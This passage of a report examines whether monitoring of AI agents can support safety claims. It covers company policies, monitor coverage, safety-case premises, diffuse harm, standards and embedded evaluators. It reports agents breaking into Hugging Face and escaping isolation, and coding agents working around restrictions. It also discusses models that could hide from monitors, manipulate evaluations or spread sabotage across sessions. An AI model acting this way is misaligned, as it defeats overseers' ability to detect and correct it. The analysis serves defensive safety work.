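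Anthropic had to revise such a belief in its August 2026 report, after its models carried out break-ins in traffic of which it sampled only 0.2%. In the example above, even a perfect monitor with that coverage would lower the risk of a single attempt only from 0.2% to 0.1996%. So monitoring could hardly have compensated for the new evidence about how the models behaved.

The elements of the argument can also fail together. Anthropic warns in its policy that future models might manipulate the evidence that people use to assess them. A model that could do this might both look harmless in tests and hide from a monitor. The remaining risk would then be higher than the product of the separate estimates suggests.

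If Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must also either keep its practice in line with that description or disclose noteworthy changes, generally in a later report. For example, it would have to disclose a cut from 25% to 10% in the share of high-impact actions that its monitors read, provided the change was noteworthy. Reports appear every three to six months and can describe the situation up to 30 days before publication, so outsiders might not learn of a change for about seven months.

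Anthropic may also redact the public version of the report, for instance to protect trade secrets or keep dangerous details from attackers. It must disclose that each redaction exists. At least 200 employees receive the full version and can object if they think the public one leaves out too much.

Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions prevent readers from judging the conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they may publish their disagreements. In other cases, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request a review. These checks are stronger than a company's own assessment alone, but the chief executive and another senior official still make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate.

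### How outsiders compare the companies

METR's comparison shows which subjects companies' policies cover. It is less useful for judging monitors, because a policy that mentions monitoring once and one that specifies coverage and response times can both count as having a safeguard. METR also originally proposed these policies, so it has some stake in their success, but it quotes them at length, so readers can check its classifications.

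In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute assessed whether seven companies had a public plan for controlling AI systems that might be misaligned, and whether they had put any such safeguards in place. It found no public plan for xAI, Zhipu, Meta or DeepSeek. Google DeepMind had an early sketch without technical details. Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned monitoring in their policies, but the institute did not count this as a plan. It found no such safeguards in place at any of the seven.

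That result is now out of date for three of the companies. OpenAI described its monitor for coding agents in March 2026, Google DeepMind published its roadmap in June, and Anthropic listed what its monitors cover in August. The institute could count only what companies had made public, so some may already have been running monitors in July 2025.

A later comparison by the institute, from the end of 2025, covers safeguards in general and is not an update of the July indicator. The institute found that Anthropic's measures were not "actionable and measurable" and that OpenAI's framework gave only illustrative examples. It found no published safety framework for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Anthropic rewrote its policy two months later, so its criticism of Anthropic applies to the old version, but the new one still has no numerical target for monitoring.

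Comparisons like these score companies on what they publish, so a company that runs an excellent monitor but publishes nothing about it scores worse than one with a mediocre monitor and a detailed policy. That is reasonable if the goal is to encourage disclosure, but a buyer can't rely on the scores to judge which of two agents is safer. GovAI's complaint that outsiders cannot judge the monitors' overall effectiveness would apply even to a company with a perfect score.

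### Whether voluntary policies are worth much

Voluntary policies can change faster than laws. OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for its stronger models within a month of tracing the Hugging Face break-in to its agents, while the EU adopted duties for high-risk systems in 2024 and has postponed most of them until December 2027. A company can also try a rule and replace it if it works badly, which is useful when nobody yet knows how to test a monitor well.

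Policies can also lead one company to adopt another's practices. Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if doing so would greatly reduce an important risk and be no more of a burden for Anthropic than for the competitor. This promise could apply if Google DeepMind demonstrated a much better monitor, though Anthropic would not have to delay its models while it worked to match it.

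Some practices then become law. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* observes that voluntary frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Lawmakers could see what developers had already agreed to do, which made it harder for the industry to argue that the requirements were impossible.

The main objection is that a company can rewrite its policy when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. In the first, it committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, issued in February 2026, replaced that commitment with ones that depend partly on what competitors do. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the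 world might be less safe.

That argument may be right, but it would justify weakening almost any costly safeguard. For example, a company whose rivals ran no monitors could use it to drop one that added 20% to its computing costs. Outsiders therefore need to know whether a promise is unconditional. The latest version of Anthropic's policy is at least clearer about this than a policy that promised a pause the company might not carry out.

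OpenAI has also loosened its rules. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model with more than "medium" risk. Under the April 2025 revision, it would consider releasing a "high risk" model after taking appropriate steps, and a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar.

Some revisions strengthen a policy. Anthropic's 2026 changes let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and required the company to disclose its redactions. OpenAI's August rules were stricter than its earlier practice. But a customer or regulator who relies on a rule today cannot know whether it will apply to next year's model.

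Companies also judge their own compliance. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, which it decided posed minimal risk. It then extended the permitted interval from three months to six because it thought rushed tests were worse. The lapse was trivial and the reason is plausible, but Anthropic made both decisions about a rule it had written itself.

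Anthropic now commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were good. Reviewers could confirm that a Risk Report appeared on time and discussed monitoring, even if the monitor missed most harmful actions.

A company can also reorganise the people who apply its policy. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Outsiders have little way to check who is right, although the answer affects how much they should trust the policy.

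The best evidence that voluntary rules can bind a company is that OpenAI has delayed its own work under them. In August it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence on smaller ones. A company that treated its policy as publicity would probably not have done this. But the pause came after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, when continuing would also have hurt OpenAI. Stronger evidence would be a company pausing because its monitor had missed too many attacks in a private test.

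SB 53 partly answers the objection because it obliges large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But companies can put their legal promises and their more ambitious ones in separate documents. Anthropic uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* summarises how the company meets the EU Code, while its *Preparedness Framework* also covers practices that go beyond the law. A promise that appears only in a voluntary document may be much harder to enforce.

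Both companies accept that their own policies are not enough. Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, asks governments to adopt harmonised rules on transparency and accountability and to support independent assessments. Both companies could publish a minimum catch rate for their monitors and let an outside evaluator test them against it without a new law.

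## Whether monitoring can support a claim that an AI system is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) says that safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and are becoming central to AI governance. The stated use matters because the disk-space agent might be safe enough on a server with nightly snapshots but too dangerous on one without them.

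A safety case can fail to support its conclusion even if the conclusion is true. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument, from February 2026, that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument relied on a survey about how people used the model, which METR considered weak evidence, partly because the sample was small. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR found that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion, but still agreed that the risk was very low because of later evidence, including METR's own tests.

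If a company's agents do no serious harm for a year, the company could mistakenly credit its monitor. The safety case has to show whether the monitor prevented serious harm or the agents never attempted any.

### The argument step by step

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, a 2025 paper, describes two ways to use monitoring in a safety case. Testers can read a model's reasoning before release and treat the absence of harmful plans as evidence that the model is trustworthy. Or monitors can catch harmful plans while the model is in use. For an agent already at work, the second kind of argument runs as follows:

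1. Every route by which the agent could do serious harm passes a monitor.
2. The monitor recognises enough of the harmful actions.
3. The response comes in time.
4. All this stays true when the model, its tools or its tasks change.
5. Therefore, the remaining risk is acceptable.

The conclusion needs all four premises, so doubts about them add up. If a company is 90% sure of each premise and its doubts are independent, it is only about 66% sure of all four (0.9⁴). The roadmap also warns that showing that a system cannot carry out one dangerous action is not a complete safety case, which has to cover every relevant catastrophic risk.

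### Routes that no monitor sees

An agent's commands go through the harness, so a monitor placed there can see all of them, but it may not see all of their effects. Suppose the disk-space agent writes a clean-up script and schedules it to run every night. The monitor reads the script once, when it would delete only temporary files. A month later, an employee stores a database in one of the folders the script cleans, and the script deletes it that night. The monitor doesn't check this deletion because no agent issued a command that night.

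A company can also be wrong about where its agents are able to go. OpenAI acknowledges that the agents in the Hugging Face incident got past controls meant to isolate them, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. A list of possible routes written before the test would probably have left out the ones the agents found.

Monitoring can stop covering even known routes. The public documents that Carlucci and colleagues studied describe monitoring that excludes some categories of code. They also describe a list of commands that agents may run without approval, but do not specify who maintains it. If staff keep adding to that list, the number of unchecked commands grows, even if each addition is sensible.

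The best reply is that a company can close routes instead of watching them. For example, it can give the disk-space agent a single account that cannot schedule jobs, open network connections or reach other servers. The few remaining routes are easy to list, and the company can monitor each one. So the premise is realistic for an agent with a small, fixed set of tools, but it depends on permissions as much as on the monitor. It is much less realistic for research agents, which need to write and run new programs across large computing clusters.

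### Harm spread over many actions

Monitors can detect many actions that are obviously harmful on their own, although their miss rates vary widely between tests. Diffuse harm, which is spread over many actions that each look harmless, is harder to detect.

Suppose the company keeps copies of db_old on four servers. On Monday, an agent tidying the first server sees in an inventory that three other copies exist, so it deletes the copy on its server as a duplicate. Nobody updates the inventory, and agents on the other servers delete their copies for the same reason on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. Each deletion looks reasonable in its own transcript, but together they remove every copy of the backup.

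No agent in this example meant harm, but a model that did could spread sabotage over many sessions in the same way. Carlucci and colleagues point out a similar weakness in code review, which judges each change separately and does not assess their combined effect on a system's security.

A monitor could in principle detect harm spread across many actions by adding up the weak signs from each. Suppose it gives each action a suspicion score. Harmless actions average 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and each step of a harmful plan scores 0.2 higher on average. If the scores vary independently, the total for *n* actions has a standard deviation of √n.

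| Actions the monitor adds up | Extra suspicion from the plan | Standard deviation of the total | Extra suspicion ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of the plan | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 100 steps of the plan | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| The same 100 steps among 10,000 actions | 20 | 100 | 0.2 |

A single step is almost impossible to distinguish from normal work. If the monitor combines the evidence from exactly the right 100 steps, an alarm set at two standard deviations would catch about half of such plans and wrongly flag about 2% of harmless groups. The advantage of combining steps disappears if they are mixed with 9,900 unrelated actions. The monitor therefore has to identify which actions belong together, and in the db_old example those actions come from four agents on four days.

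Anthropic has released a tool for a related problem, detecting people who spread their misuse of Claude over many requests. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the tool entered public beta in November 2026. It serves business customers whose conversations Anthropic does not retain, and the data stays in the customer's own cloud. This is one way to link requests without giving the developer the records, but someone still has to keep them. The tool looks for misuse by people, so it is not evidence that monitors can detect diffuse harm by agents.

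Companies can also check the results of agents' actions instead of the actions themselves. A program that counts the copies of each backup every night, and stops all deletions when fewer than two remain, would have raised an alarm on Wednesday night and saved the last copy. It could have done this without any analysis of the agents' actions. Carlucci and colleagues describe similar automatic tests that flag code changes that break a rule about the system's security.

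These checks work only if the company can say in advance what must stay true. It can do that for backups, but probably not for a study of whether a new model is safe, in which an agent makes a hundred slightly poor choices. Nobody knows beforehand what the study should find, so no simple count would show that it went wrong. Current evidence does not support relying on monitors to catch this kind of harm.

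### Whether the response comes in time

The response is fast enough if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop the agent < time until the harm is irreversible

A review after the session comfortably leaves time to recover a deleted folder that the server can restore for a week, but only a check before the action is early enough to stop a password leak.

Deciding whether to stop an agent is often the slowest step, as it was when OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop one that a monitor had detected within 15 minutes. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection and now halts training without waiting for a human decision if monitoring detects that a model has connected anyway.

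Automatic halting suits this case because a model in isolated training has no legitimate reason to be online, so any connection is a clear warning sign, and a false alarm wastes only some computing time. Being online is not a clear warning sign for a coding agent that uses the internet all day, and stopping the agent halfway through an update could break a service. The premise is therefore sound for actions that the company can undo within a known period, and for those that a monitor reliably checks beforehand. It is much less certain when a person must interpret an ambiguous alert while the agent keeps working.

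### Models, tools and tasks that change

A safety case describes a system at one moment, so it may not hold after the system changes. A new model may write out less of its reasoning, and a new tool may let the agent act in ways that no monitor covers.

Safeguards can also weaken without anyone intending it. Carlucci and colleagues used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which examines how ordinary variation in people's work can build up into danger without any single failure. They found that such variation could gradually make safeguards less well calibrated and less independent. For example, busy reviewers might start closing alerts faster, and engineers might then raise the alert threshold so that reviewers get fewer of them. Each change would be small, but the monitoring in use would no longer match what the company had tested.

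A company can state in its safety case when the argument stops applying. The argument would cover one model version, a fixed list of tools and a described set of tasks. If any of these changed, the company would suspend the argument until the monitor passed its tests again. Regular tests of the whole process, including the reviewers, would catch slower changes.

A business that rents a model can do this if the provider lets it stay on one version. Developers would find it harder, because a model changes throughout training and may become capable of new kinds of harm before anyone has tested for them. Carlucci and colleagues say safeguards must match or exceed the model's actual capabilities at all times, and no developer has shown that it meets this standard.

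### When the remaining risk is acceptable

Even if the premises hold, monitoring will miss some harm, and the company has to decide how much it can accept. In the earlier worked example, monitoring caught about seven of ten harmful sessions a month and missed roughly 34 a year. If each missed session cost $500 to repair, the yearly loss would be about $17,000, which a large company might accept. At $50,000 each, the loss would be about $1.7 million. If any one of them could cause a catastrophe, the same monitor would be far from adequate.

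Companies can estimate ordinary losses from their own incidents, but Carlucci and colleagues explain that this approach does not work for a catastrophic loss of control over AI. No such event has ever happened, there is no established way to break one into steps with probabilities, and tests of how inclined models are to cause one are still immature. A precise figure for this risk therefore mostly reflects the judgement of the company that gives it.

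The premises hold to very different degrees in different uses.

| Use | Every route passes a monitor | The monitor recognises enough harm | The response comes in time | It stays true after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a server that has snapshots, with few permissions | Realistic | Good enough if simple checks protect the backups | Yes, if review takes less than the snapshot period | Yes, if the model and tools stay fixed |
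| Writing code for a company's products | Mostly, if all agents use the same harness | For obvious actions, but less so for subtle faults | Yes, if the check comes before the code is merged | Only with repeated tests |
| AI research with an unreleased model | Doubtful | Not for diffuse harm | Only for clear signals or reversible actions | Weakest, because the model keeps changing |

Monitoring can therefore support much of a safety case for the server, but only a small part of one for the unreleased model. This is unfortunate because developers most need assurance about the models they use to build later models.

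### What other industries can measure

Other industries also rely on systems that intervene when something goes wrong. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) describes IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdowns. The standard sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels by how much they reduce risk.

For a function needed no more than once a year, each level sets a range for the probability that it fails when needed. At level 1, the lowest, the range is one in 10 to one in 100. Each level is ten times stricter than the one below, so at level 4 the range is one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. Claude Code's auto mode missed 17% of the real overeager actions in Anthropic's test, so it would not even reach level 1.

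That comparison makes auto mode look better than it should, because a monitor for busy agents is needed far more than once a year. For functions used that often, IEC 61508 instead limits dangerous failures per hour, and level 1 allows at most about one every eleven years.

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that engineers can set the required safety integrity level for an AI system in the same way as for any other control system. The level depends on the consequences of faulty behaviour, so engineers can treat the system itself as a black box. By this method, a company could require a higher level for a monitor protecting customer data than for one protecting temporary files.

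The difficult part is proving that an AI monitor achieves the level. The maker of a shutdown valve can test thousands of valves that all do the same job, closing when the pressure passes a limit, and engineers can measure how the parts wear out. An AI monitor's mistakes come from misinterpreting what it reviews, and the next harmful action may not resemble any in the test.

Ordinary software doesn't wear out either, so IEC 61508 deals with it largely by recommending or discouraging design techniques at each level. *AI at work* (2021) found that the standard did not consider the specific features of AI systems. At the lowest level, the standard neither recommended nor discouraged using AI to correct errors. Standards bodies were then drafting a document on AI and functional safety, but a list of good techniques would not show how often a monitor misses risky actions.

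The closest parallel to monitoring an agent comes from aviation. F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft from the standards organisation ASTM, describes "run-time assurance", which allows an aircraft to use a function that nobody has fully verified. Its main parts are:

- the unverified function, which can be a machine-learning autopilot
- a safety monitor that watches for the aircraft approaching a limit
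- a recovery function that can bring the aircraft back to safety
- a switch that hands control from the first function to the recovery function

One of the standard's examples is a system that prevents an aircraft from hitting the ground. This design does not depend on the autopilot always being right, just as a check before action does not depend on the agent. The standard also gives an example of a timing requirement, so it treats response speed as part of the design. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include staff of the US aviation regulator and Boeing, explain the reasoning behind the standard in a paper on its second revision.

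It is uncertain whether the aviation approach would work for AI agents, for two reasons. First, an aircraft's safety monitor can check height and speed against the terrain ahead using a numerical limit, while an agent's monitor has to judge questions such as whether an employee would have wanted a folder deleted. Second, if the agent's monitor is a language model, it is itself a complex function that nobody has fully verified, so it could not simply replace the safety monitor in the aviation design. A fixed rule that holds every large deletion for approval would fit that design better.

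Aircraft and AI agents also differ in how they can recover. A ground-avoidance system can make the aircraft climb, which is nearly always the right response. Pausing an agent is often safe too, but pausing it halfway through moving a database could leave both copies unusable.

Lee and colleagues argue that traditional safety cases rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, and that AI agents have none of these. OpenAI also accepts that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because more capable models bring new kinds of complexity. Run-time assurance is still a useful model for the simplest agents, where a company can write the agent's limits as rules and knows that stopping it is safe.

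### How outsiders could check the premises

In November 2026, monika_j and Hobbhahn proposed six claims about monitoring that an outside evaluator could test at an AI developer. They include the claims about coverage and detection described earlier, and the claim that the monitors can be trusted. The proposal also considers whether the developer would disclose an incident appropriately. It leaves out blocking and sandboxes, so it would test whether anyone notices an agent's misconduct, but not whether they could contain it.

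The proposal builds on Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which recommends that developers state their safety claims and evaluators try to verify or refute them. This method is based partly on independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. It suits a safety case because an evaluator can say which premise failed instead of giving the company a single grade.

An evaluator who sees only the finished model cannot test these claims. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that risk also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover all deployments and how it responds to warnings. Apollo carries out embedded evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound because questioning a model would not reveal that its developer monitors only 0.2% of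 some traffic.

Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit such evaluators, called embedded assessors, in October and November 2026. In an earlier, similar arrangement, both companies, along with Google and Meta, gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like" access for a team from METR. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to redact some sensitive information.

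OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The organisations have also published some of the terms themselves, for example in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Main terms |
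|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that monitors may have missed | A separate test of the monitors has preliminary agreement |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with no publication of results on internal-only models |
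| Goodfire | Models' internal activity, to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's planned test of the monitors would most directly assess whether they recognise enough harm. METR's search for misconduct that the monitors missed could also help by supplying real cases to test them on. Apollo's work would show whether monitors can still rely on reasoning text.

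The terms limit what these assessors can establish. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a critic of the programme said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation.

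These restrictions make it harder for an assessor to check the premise about timely response. Before the Hugging Face break-in, different teams at OpenAI had each seen part of the problem. An assessor with access to transcripts and monitors could have found the alerts, but would have needed to speak to staff or read their messages to learn why nobody stopped the test. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

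OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and explain how redactions affect its conclusions, so readers will know roughly how much is missing.

Such gaps can be large. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to trust its judgement on much of the evidence. A report on a monitor's weaknesses could have the same problem.

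Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR deserves less trust than this requires. Gyges says METR has too few staff and lacks independence, citing METR's disclosure that some employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. METR's criticism of the February risk report suggests that those ties have not stopped it from disagreeing with Anthropic in public. Gyges also questions METR's authority, and this objection is harder to answer because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

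GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends more demanding arrangements, in which assessments run continuously and cover at least three subjects: the monitoring of internal agents, their security controls and permissions, and model alignment. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Continuous access would help them test the premise about change, which they can hardly do in a six-week visit, and let them check whether the company had fixed the problems they found. But Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

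### Monitoring and making models trustworthy

Monitoring uses computing power and the time of skilled researchers, who are scarce. A company could use some of these resources to make its models more trustworthy instead. A monitor could also give a company false confidence and lead it to deploy a model it would otherwise have withheld. In that case, a mediocre monitor might leave the public worse off than having no monitor at all.

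The usual reply is that monitoring is one layer among several. OpenAI lists it alongside model alignment, sandboxes and safeguards that block actions. If the layers fail independently, as in the earlier sabotage example, halving the number of attempts reduces the risk as much as halving the monitor's miss rate. A company should then spend any additional money on whichever costs less to halve.

The two kinds of work also depend on each other. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that developers should be able to make confidently if they are to continue safely: training did not reward the model for subverting its developer, strong tests found no tendency to do so, the model never attempted it in internal use, and monitors would detect subversive reasoning. A developer can hardly make the third claim without having monitored the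 model. Monitoring in turn works better if training leaves the model's reasoning readable.

Monitors can also help researchers find problems to fix. OpenAI's monitor, for example, revealed that coding agents were too willing to work around restrictions. But if developers train a model until the monitor stops raising alarms, the model may learn to avoid triggering the monitor without behaving any better. The absence of alarms would then no longer be good evidence for a safety case.

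The case for monitoring is strongest for agents whose possible damage is easy to recognise and limit. A company that uses an agent to tidy servers can add monitors, snapshots and narrow permissions today, but it probably cannot retrain the model. The case is weaker for an unreleased model that does AI research, because a better monitor reduces only the risks that monitoring can detect. Making the model more trustworthy also reduces the risk from diffuse harm and from routes to harm that nobody thought to watch.
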